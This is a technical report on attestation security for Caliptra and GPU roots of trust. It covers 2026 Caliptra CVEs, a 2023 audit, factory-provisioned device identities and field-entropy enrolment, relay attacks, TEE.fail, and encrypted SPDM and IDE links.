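Under CVE-2026-11836, a signed permission to unlock debugging on one production chip could also unlock another that shared the same unlock key. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), an attacker needed access to the chipmaker's service for signing these permissions, and could not reuse old ones or unlock devices that did not share the key. Caliptra's keys change while debugging is on, so a report from an unlocked chip should show that it is unlocked, but a report made after the chip has been locked and restarted may not show that it ever was.

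The table below also includes two flaws that are less relevant to attestation, reported in Lutra Security's *AES-256-GCM Authentication Tag Does Not Cover First Ciphertext Blocks* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026).

| Flaw | Effect | Affected versions | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-11835 | Altered Caliptra firmware can run while the report shows the verified version's hash | ROM 2.1.0–2.1.1 | 5.6 |
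| CVE-2026-5818 | A live update can install MCU firmware that Caliptra hasn't verified | Runtime 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 7.2 |
| CVE-2026-11836 | Permission to debug one device can unlock another | ROM 2.0.0–2.0.2 and 2.1.0–2.1.1; firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 1.8 |
| CVE-2026-6458 | Changes to the first part of some encrypted data can go unnoticed | Runtime 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 5.1 |
| CVE-2026-7328 | Privileged code in the chip can put Caliptra out of service | Runtime 2.1.0 | 6.8 |

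Operators should check version numbers against the official records. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), a database entry converted automatically from the official record, gives 2.0.1 as the fixed version, but the official record lists that version as affected. A scanner that relied on the converted entry could pass a vulnerable chip.

### Why the ROM flaw stays in chips already made

An operator can remove CVE-2026-5818 by installing newer runtime firmware, but can't remove CVE-2026-11835 that way, because the foundry builds the ROM into the chip's circuits. ROM version 2.1.2 fixes the flaw, according to Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026). TOCTOU, short for "time of check, time of use", is the usual name for a flaw in which something can change between being checked and being used. Chips made with the old ROM keep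 the flaw for as long as they are in service.

The owner of such a chip can still reduce the risk by keeping the MCU's firmware up to date, which makes it harder for an attacker to meet the second condition. A full restart before each attestation should also help, since according to the official record the fault is in the routine for updating without a restart. Neither measure repairs the ROM, and an attacker who regains control of the MCU after the restart can try again.

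A verifier also can't exclude the faulty ROM by requiring a minimum security version. CHIPS Alliance numbers the ROM and the firmware separately, and only the updatable firmware has security versions, so a chip with ROM 2.1.0 may still be running fully updated firmware. The operator needs the ROM version from the chipmaker, or a list of the models that contain the faulty ROM.

It is unclear whether any chips shipped with the flaw, because the official record lists no products. The dates suggest that few could have reached customers before the disclosure. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists affected software releases from February and March 2026, and a chipmaker typically needs many months to turn a finished design into a product. But some chips may have been in fabrication in August, and their makers would then have had to choose between delaying the product and selling it with the flaw.

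Earlier Caliptra products don't settle the question. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) reported that chips with Caliptra would start to appear in 2026, but it covered version 1.0, which doesn't have this flaw. Axiado's control chips also offer version 1.0. A buyer of a newer chip should get the exact ROM version in writing, along with the chipmaker's explanation of which code can write to the memory Caliptra uses.

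### The audit before the first release

Nobody can patch a ROM after fabrication, so it is best to find its flaws before then. Microsoft had NCC Group review Caliptra in August and September 2023 under the S.A.F.E. programme. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) gives the version as 0.9, so the audit came before the first full release in 2024.

Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the work. They reported 26 findings:

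| Risk | Findings |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 5 |
| Low | 6 |
| Informational | 13 |

The Caliptra team addressed all 26 before NCC Group published the report that October. It resolved one of the informational findings by documenting the behaviour instead of changing the code.

One high-risk finding was very similar to CVE-2026-11835. Hostile code elsewhere in the chip could make the ROM verify a clean image and then run a malicious one, because Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip. The team fixed this with a separate circuit that only Caliptra can reach.

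The other high-risk finding was in the service that creates and uses keys for the rest of the chip. One user's request could change the key that signed another user's data, so the signature no longer matched the certificate. A verifier might then reject a healthy device. Unlike the ROM flaw, this threatened the reliability of attestation more than it helped an attacker hide.

The auditors praised the decision to write Caliptra in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. But the code contained hundreds of blocks marked "unsafe", where some of Rust's usual checks don't apply, and the auditors did not have time to review them all. They focused on the blocks an attacker could reach from outside Caliptra and found one memory error, which they rated low-risk. They consulted the hardware code where necessary, but it was not formally part of the audit.

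They were less satisfied with the protection against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip at a precise moment to make it skip an instruction or misread a value. They considered software defences useful for lowering the attacker's success rate but recommended adding hardware sensors, because someone who has the chip for a long time can keep trying.

Caliptra has had more scrutiny since. In slides from 2025, CHIPS Alliance describes the circuits, ROM and firmware as audited under S.A.F.E., and Bryankel reports that outside firms formally verify the design. ROM 2.1.0 still had a fault of the kind that NCC Group found in 2023, in the code for subsystem mode, which did not exist at the time of the first audit. A clean review of one version is therefore weak evidence that the new parts of the next version are secure.

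### Does openness explain why these flaws are known?

Caliptra is small, public and heavily reviewed, yet its ROM could still attest to code it had not checked. A sceptic can argue that the same could happen in a larger root of trust that fewer people have examined. Caliptra's supporters can answer that people know about the flaw because the project works in public. The project can issue its own CVE numbers, and it disclosed which versions were affected and that attestation reports would not show the attack.

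Both are right, though the evidence supports a narrower claim for openness than the founders make. They argue that an open design lets a whole community find mistakes, but the known finders were all close to the project. Microsoft hired NCC Group, and NVIDIA, whose researchers found CVE-2026-5818 and CVE-2026-6458, is a founder. NCC Group and NVIDIA's researchers could have read the code even if the founding companies had kept it private. The record for CVE-2026-11835 credits nobody.

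Outsiders also find flaws in closed products. Binarly showed that a Supermicro BMC would run an altered kernel despite its root of trust, without any help from published source code. Other vendors have disclosed comparable problems:

- BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* lists flaws in SROOT, a piece of firmware on NVIDIA's DGX Spark computer. One of them, CVE-2025-33197, could let an attacker run code or stop the device from working. NVIDIA credits its own research team with finding it. Despite the name, it is unclear whether SROOT is a root of trust.
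- NVIDIA's Jetson and IGX Orin modules, small computers for robots and industrial equipment, had a flaw in the processor's recovery mode. According to heise online's *AI platforms*, someone with physical access could use it to run malicious code.
- ONEKEY's *Security Advisory* describes a way around secure boot on Jetson modules that exposes the key to the encrypted disk. It also requires physical access.

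As described, these flaws let an attacker run code, bypass secure boot or read secrets. None is a documented case of a false attestation report, so none exactly matches CVE-2026-11835.

Counting published flaws doesn't show which approach is safer. Intel (2026) states that from 2023 to 2025 AMD reported seven times as many vulnerabilities in its root-of-trust firmware as Intel did in its own. Intel, AMD's main competitor in server processors, published the figure to promote its own products. Even if the count is accurate, AMD may have had worse firmware, looked harder for flaws or disclosed more of what it found.

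Openness makes a clearer difference after a flaw becomes public. Anyone can compare Caliptra's ROM 2.1.1 with 2.1.2 and judge whether the fix is complete. With closed firmware, a buyer usually has to trust the vendor that an update works, or find someone who can check the compiled code, as Binarly did with Supermicro's first fix.

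## Whether an identity made at the factory can be trusted

A signed report describes the GPU in a particular slot only if that GPU alone holds the signing key and produced the report itself. Someone at the factory could have kept a copy of the chip's secret, which would let them sign any measurements they liked. A malicious card could also forward the verifier's challenges to a genuine card elsewhere and return that card's responses.

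### How a Caliptra chip gets its secret

All of a Caliptra chip's keys descend from its unique device secret (UDS). The factory burns a random number, the UDS seed, into the chip's fuses. For chips in subsystem mode, CHIPS Alliance gives three ways to produce this number:

| Source of the seed | What a thief would have to copy |
|---|---|
| The chip's own random number generator | A number that stays inside the chip |
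| Outside equipment, such as a hardware security module | A number that the factory's equipment handles |
| The chip's generator combined with a value from the factory | Both numbers, if the method of combining them is sound |

Chips in passive mode follow the older Caliptra 1.x procedure, in which the number comes from outside.

When the chip generates its own seed, the process has four steps:

1. The factory puts the chip in its manufacturing state and sets a bit that requests a seed.
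2. Caliptra's ROM finds the bit at power-on, checks the manufacturing state again and reads a random number from the generator.
3. The ROM writes the number to the circuits that control the fuses, at an address the chipmaker fixed during design.
4. The ROM signals that it has finished, and the factory's equipment starts the burning of the fuses.

The factory equipment never needs access to the seed. That protects the seed from a dishonest factory worker, but not from the chipmaker, who designed the path to the fuses and could have added a circuit that copies the seed on its way there. The specification gives the seed's length as 384 bits in one place and 512 in another, but either is too long to guess.

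The fuses hold the seed in encrypted form. At each cold start, Caliptra's hardware decrypts it with a key built into the circuits, uses the resulting UDS to derive the first identity key, and then clears the UDS. A thief who copies the fuses therefore also needs the built-in key to recover the UDS.

That protection is limited because a whole class of chips shares the built-in key. The specification advises designers to assume that any such shared key has low value, falling to zero within "a number of quarters". An attacker can read the key by taking apart a single chip, whose loss nobody will notice, and seeds stolen earlier then become usable.

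### How the vendor certifies the chip

The UDS gives the chip a private key, but a verifier has no reason to trust the matching public key until the vendor certifies it. The certified identity is the IDevID. To get the certificate, the factory asks the chip for a certificate signing request, a short file with the public key and the details that should appear in the certificate:

1. The factory burns identifying details, such as the chip's serial number, into fuses.
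2. It sets another bit, which tells Caliptra's ROM to produce a request.
3. The ROM derives the IDevID key pair from the UDS and puts the request in memory that the factory's equipment can read.
4. The equipment collects the request and passes it to the vendor's certificate authority, which keeps its signing key in a hardware security module.
5. The authority signs the certificate.

The private key stays inside Caliptra. The chip signs the certificate request with the key being certified, which proves that the requester has the private key but not that the requester is a chip. Anyone with a laptop can make a key pair and sign a request with it.

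### The specification's own threat analysis

The Caliptra specification lists four properties of an ideal IDevID: nobody outside Caliptra can alter it, nothing except a Caliptra chip of the right class can impersonate it, nobody can clone it to another chip, and nobody can extract its private key. According to the specification, Caliptra 1.0 alone does not fully provide these properties.

Its example is an attacker in the middle of the supply chain who submits their own certificate request to the vendor's certificate authority. If the authority signs it, the attacker has a valid IDevID certificate for a key on an ordinary computer. The attacker could then fabricate a complete set of Caliptra certificates and report any firmware hash. A vendor could look for this by comparing the number of certificates issued with the number of chips made, but the totals would still match if the attacker replaced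 each genuine request with one of their own.

Caliptra 2.0 protects the integrity of certificate requests, so an attacker who changes one on its way to the authority should fail. Products based on version 1.0, such as Axiado's control chips, rely more on the factory's own controls. Protecting the requests doesn't help if someone copies the UDS, because they can derive the chip's private key from it and use the chip's genuine certificate.

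The specification therefore directs vendors to examine whether the equipment that injects seeds could put the same encrypted seed into several chips, or use the shared built-in key to reveal the UDS. Two chips of one class with the same seed would have the same IDevID key, so either could sign as the other.

Chips with duplicate keys should be easy to find. Under Caliptra's rules, a certificate's serial number is computed from the public key, so two chips with the same key get the same number. The vendor can search for repeated numbers across all the chips it has made, and an operator can search its own fleet. These searches can't detect a stolen key that the thief only keeps in a file.

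An attacker could also extract the secret from a finished chip by measuring its power use or disturbing its operation. The specification prioritizes preventing attacks that leave the chip working, because the attacker could then return it to the supply chain and silently impersonate it later. It requires fuses that an attacker cannot read without destroying the chip. An attacker who destroyed the chip to read them would have to supply a counterfeit in its place, which is harder.

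Vendors have good commercial reasons to guard these secrets from thieves, since the same identities protect their repair business and confidential computing. Those reasons are less reassuring to an operator who suspects the vendor itself, because a vendor that injects seeds from outside can keep a copy of every one.

### How new randomness shuts out a thief

The vendor can't renew an IDevID. Caliptra's remedy is the LDevID, which also depends on field entropy, the random value that the device burns into its fuses after delivery and that the factory never had. The operator enrols a new card as follows:

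1. The operator checks the card's IDevID certificate, along with evidence from other sources that the card is genuine.
2. The operator instructs the device to program field entropy.
3. The device resets and derives a new LDevID from the UDS and the field entropy together.
4. The operator registers the new LDevID public key.
5. From then on, the operator refuses any other LDevID for that card, even one with a valid signature from its IDevID key.

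The earlier DICE example can show why the last step is necessary. There, the toy keyed hash was the last two digits of 7 × secret + input, and the LDevID secret was 58. Suppose that the chip's UDS leads to an intermediate value of 20, which a thief with the UDS can also compute. The chip then mixes in the field entropy:

| Field entropy | LDevID secret | LDevID public key | Who can compute the secret |
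|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blank fuses) | 40 | 36 | The chip before enrolment, and the thief |
| 18 (programmed by the device) | 58 | 47 | The chip after enrolment |
| 5 (invented by the thief) | 45 | 41 | The thief |

The operator registers key 47. The thief can't sign for 47 without knowing 18, but has the IDevID private key and can use it to sign a valid certificate for key 41. A verifier that only followed the certificate chain would accept 41, but the operator's verifier rejects it because the registered key is 47.

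With numbers this small, the thief could try every value. A real field entropy slot holds 16 bytes, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

Only a new key shuts out a thief who already has the IDevID key. Caliptra also permits operators to skip the fuses and issue their own certificate for the IDevID key. This can help with keeping an inventory, but the certificate covers the same key the thief has.

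### A timeline of one stolen secret

Suppose a thief at the factory copies a card's seed and already has the built-in key, so the thief can compute the UDS. The dates are invented.

| Date | Event | Can the thief sign as this card? |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The factory burns the seed, and the vendor certifies the IDevID | Yes |
| March 20 | The card is in transit | Yes |
| April 2 | The operator receives the card but has not enrolled it | Yes |
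| April 3 | The device programs field entropy, and the operator registers the LDevID | Only by interfering with the enrolment |
| April 4 onwards | The operator accepts only the registered LDevID | Not to the operator |
| April 4 onwards | A tenant checks only the vendor's certificate chain | Yes, to that tenant |
| January | The card goes away for repair, and a technician working with the thief reads its fuses | Yes, until the operator removes the old LDevID from the register |
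| February | The card returns, and the operator programs the second slot and enrols it again | Only by interfering with the new enrolment |

Field entropy protects only verifiers that know which LDevID to expect. A cloud tenant who downloads the vendor's root certificate and checks everything under it doesn't know this, so an attacker with the stolen secret can still fool that tenant in April and for as long as the vendor's certificate remains valid. An operator could close this gap by giving tenants a signed list of its registered keys, but the tenants would then have to trust the operator.

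Some devices may not offer an identity that the operator can renew. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a certificate chain for NVIDIA's H100 that goes directly from the identity fused at the factory to the key that signs reports, with no renewable identity between them.

### What enrolment can't fix

The scheme depends on the first enrolment. A thief who already has the UDS can offer the operator a false LDevID at that moment, with a valid IDevID signature. CHIPS Alliance therefore warns that the IDevID can't be the operator's only reason to accept the new key, and that enrolment must withstand a remote attacker between the operator and the device. The operator can, for example, enrol cards in a closed room over a direct connection, with no route to an outside network.

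Enrolling a card in a closed room keeps out an attacker on the network, but it doesn't help if the card is already a counterfeit. If someone swapped the card in transit for a copy containing the stolen UDS, the operator would instruct the counterfeit to program new randomness and then register the new LDevID key it produced. Every later check would pass. Caliptra's designers exclude this case by assuming that the attacker can't fully impersonate the part during enrolment, so the operator also needs physical evidence, such as the component images that Apple compares when its servers arrive.

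Operators also can't repeat the process often, because Caliptra has only two 16-byte slots for field entropy, in fuses that nobody can rewrite. An operator who fills both at the first enrolment can't add new entropy when a card comes back from repair. Using one slot at a time seems better for most fleets, since 16 bytes are already impossible to guess. If both slots are full when a card is sold second-hand, the chip still works, but the buyer inherits an LDevID whose secret somebody may have read earlier.

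Repair is a particular weakness because the fuses already hold both secrets by then. According to the specification, field entropy does not defend against an attacker who gets the fuse data after programming, for example when a device goes back to the manufacturer. The owner can use the second slot to program new field entropy after one return, but after a second return it is safer to ask for a new part.

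How much this matters depends on what the repairer does to the chip. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the life-cycle state for returned chips marks the end of their working life, so a chip in that state should not return to the fleet. But a repairer who replaces a fan on the chip's board doesn't need to change the chip's state, and that card does return.

Caliptra has no general service for revoking LDevID certificates, so the operator has to keep its own list of acceptable keys and delete a card's entry when the card leaves. Before disposing of a chip, the operator can also use Caliptra's "scrap" state, which erases the secrets in the fuses.

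### Relayed reports

A hostile device can pass attestation without stealing any secret if it can relay the verifier's questions to a genuine device. *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes this attack for TPMs and names it the "cuckoo attack". Malware on a user's computer forwards the verifier's questions to a TPM in a machine that the attacker controls. That TPM is authentic and its machine runs approved software, so the signed report correctly describes that machine. The user concludes that the local computer is safe and types in a password, which the malware captures.

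The maker's certificate doesn't protect the user, because it proves only that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, not which one. Parno expressed the problem in formal logic and traced it to the rule that a user who doesn't already know the local TPM's key must rely on the computer to identify its TPM.

The same attack on a server might go like this:

1. An interceptor replaces a network card with a hostile one and keeps the genuine card running elsewhere.
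2. The operator's verifier sends a new nonce to the card in the slot.
3. The hostile card forwards the request to the genuine card.
4. The genuine card signs the nonce and its own measurements, which match the vendor's reference values.
5. The hostile card returns the answer, and the verifier accepts it.

The nonce does not stop the interceptor, because the genuine card signs it on request. The serial number also matches the delivery note, because the interceptor kept the card that the operator ordered.

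Parno showed that cutting the server off from outside networks doesn't stop this. An attacker with physical possession of a TPM can try to extract its private key and give the key to the malware, which can then imitate the TPM offline. A hardware attacker could more simply build a counterfeit card with the genuine chip on its board and pass the questions to that chip.

Timing the answers doesn't help much either. The TPMs of 2008 took half a second or more for the relevant operations, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times. Newer devices are faster, but a verifier would have to predict the timing of each answer very closely. If response times normally vary by one millisecond, an attacker could hide a round trip through optical fibre to a machine about 100 kilometres away.

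Parno considered several ways to connect a key to a particular machine. The maker could print a hash of the TPM's public key on the case as a barcode, or add a connector wired directly to the TPM. Someone could cover the barcode with another one. A direct wire works well against malware, which can't get between the user and the chip, but less well against an implant, which violates Parno's assumption that the computer's hardware is sound. A BMC also has wires that run to a known slot, but if the card in that slot is hostile, they connect the BMC directly to the attacker's hardware.

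Enrolment limits the attack considerably. If the operator accepts only registered LDevIDs, a hostile card must get its report from the genuine card whose key is registered, not just any genuine card. An attacker who swaps a card after enrolment must keep the original running and connected. One who swaps it before enrolment can relay the enrolment too, so the operator registers the distant card by mistake.

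### Borrowed GPU reports

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, demonstrated something close to a relay with NVIDIA GPUs. The main target was the server's central processor, which confidential computing relies on to encrypt a tenant's virtual machine in memory and to sign a report that this protection is on. By observing traffic between the processor and memory, the researchers recovered an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. They could then sign false reports for virtual machines that had no protection.

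Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a set-up.

With a false report for the virtual machine, the researchers could present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed the GPU check while running AI workloads without any of the protection the check was meant to confirm. Because the attestation was genuine, the attack didn't require stealing the GPU's own key, and the poster doesn't describe any such theft.

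The result shows that once an attacker can forge the processor's report, a valid GPU report no longer proves that the tenant's work is running on that GPU.

Intel and AMD both replied that they do not aim to stop attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice that names several generations of Xeon processors, restated the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's newest server processors leaked other keys in the same research, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for mitigations. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

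That position is defensible for servers in a well-guarded building, where the operator controls who can open the case, but it leaves tenants exposed if the operator is the attacker. The danger from factory implants is smaller than the price of the equipment suggests, because the researchers also had to change the host's operating system and coordinate it with their measurements. An extra part on the memory bus would not have been enough alone.

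A quick fix is unlikely because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that an update can't change how current processors encrypt memory. The researchers instead suggest checking that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. The second is much the same as keeping a register of LDevIDs.

### What an encrypted link adds

A verifier can make relaying less useful by requesting the report and sending its data in the same SPDM session. A hostile card can forward the key exchange to a genuine card, but it does not obtain the session keys.

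NVIDIA's H100 uses such a session between the driver in the tenant's virtual machine and a processor in the GPU. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the two derive 44 keys from the shared secret, with separate keys for commands, error reports and data in each direction. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the data crosses PCIe encrypted, through a "bounce buffer" in memory that the host can read. An attacker on the bus can copy the data but can't decrypt it.

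The same study found that the encryption did not cover some of the information that accompanies commands on the H100. A hostile host could read this information and alter it to repeat, reorder or drop commands to the GPU, but could not rewrite the commands' contents.

PCIe also has its own encryption, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). Circuits at each end of the link encrypt packets and detect changes to them, and can receive their keys through an SPDM session. This protects ordinary PCIe traffic without a bounce buffer. A relay would then have to carry all of a GPU's traffic to the genuine GPU, not just a few short requests, which would be difficult over a long distance.

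Even so, the encryption ties the data to whoever holds the keys, not to a slot:

| Attacker | Signed report alone | Report and data in one session |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile card that relays to a genuine one | Passes, and receives the data | Passes, but can't read the data |
| Thief's device with a copied UDS, no field entropy in use | Passes, and receives the data | Passes, and receives the data |
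| Same device, after the genuine card's enrolment | Fails against the register | Fails against the register |
| Genuine card with an implant | Passes if the measurements match | Passes if the measurements match, and receives the data |

The main gain, shown in the first row, is that simple eavesdropping no longer works. A relaying card that can't read the data can still interrupt it, or record how much passes and when. An attacker who physically controls the genuine card also has more time to attack it directly.

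For the implant in the last row, encryption may even help the attacker, because the hostile device has the keys and an operator monitoring the bus can no longer read what it sends.

### The 2026 device-assignment draft

Tenants who use a remote verifier have a further problem. The verifier didn't take part in the SPDM session, so it receives only what the virtual machine forwards. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a common format for this evidence. It is a draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and the June version expires on December 25, 2026.

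Under the draft, a program in the tenant's virtual machine, called the lead attester, receives a nonce from the verifier and passes it to the processor and to every assigned device. It combines their reports into one package and signs it. For each SPDM device, the package can include the certificates, the measurements and enough of the signed exchange for the verifier to repeat the signature check. Each device's entry takes its name from the device's certificate, so an operator can look the device up in a register.

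The package can also contain an interface report from TDISP, a part of the PCIe standard that lets a virtual machine lock a device's configuration before trusting it. The report lists the address ranges through which the virtual machine uses the device, and other settings. The device provides the report only while locked, when its firmware is supposed to block changes from outside. The report comes closest to describing a physical connection, since it covers the specific interface the tenant received. But the device's own firmware enforces the lock and supplies the report, so the verifier has to trust the firmware first.

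The signature over the whole package shows that one virtual machine gathered all the reports in answer to one nonce, but not that the devices are in the same computer. An attacker who could forge the virtual machine's evidence, as in the TEE.fail work, could collect a GPU report from another computer and sign the package with a key they chose.

The draft's security considerations don't discuss relaying. The draft also has an entry for older PCIe devices that can't attest. These devices have to supply only a vendor number and a device number, which any counterfeit can copy, so a verifier should treat the entry as a label rather than proof of identity. For devices that support SPDM, Poirier and colleagues add no security rules beyond SPDM's own, so each operator has to decide whether to require a registered identity, an encrypted link or both before releasing a model to the GPU.
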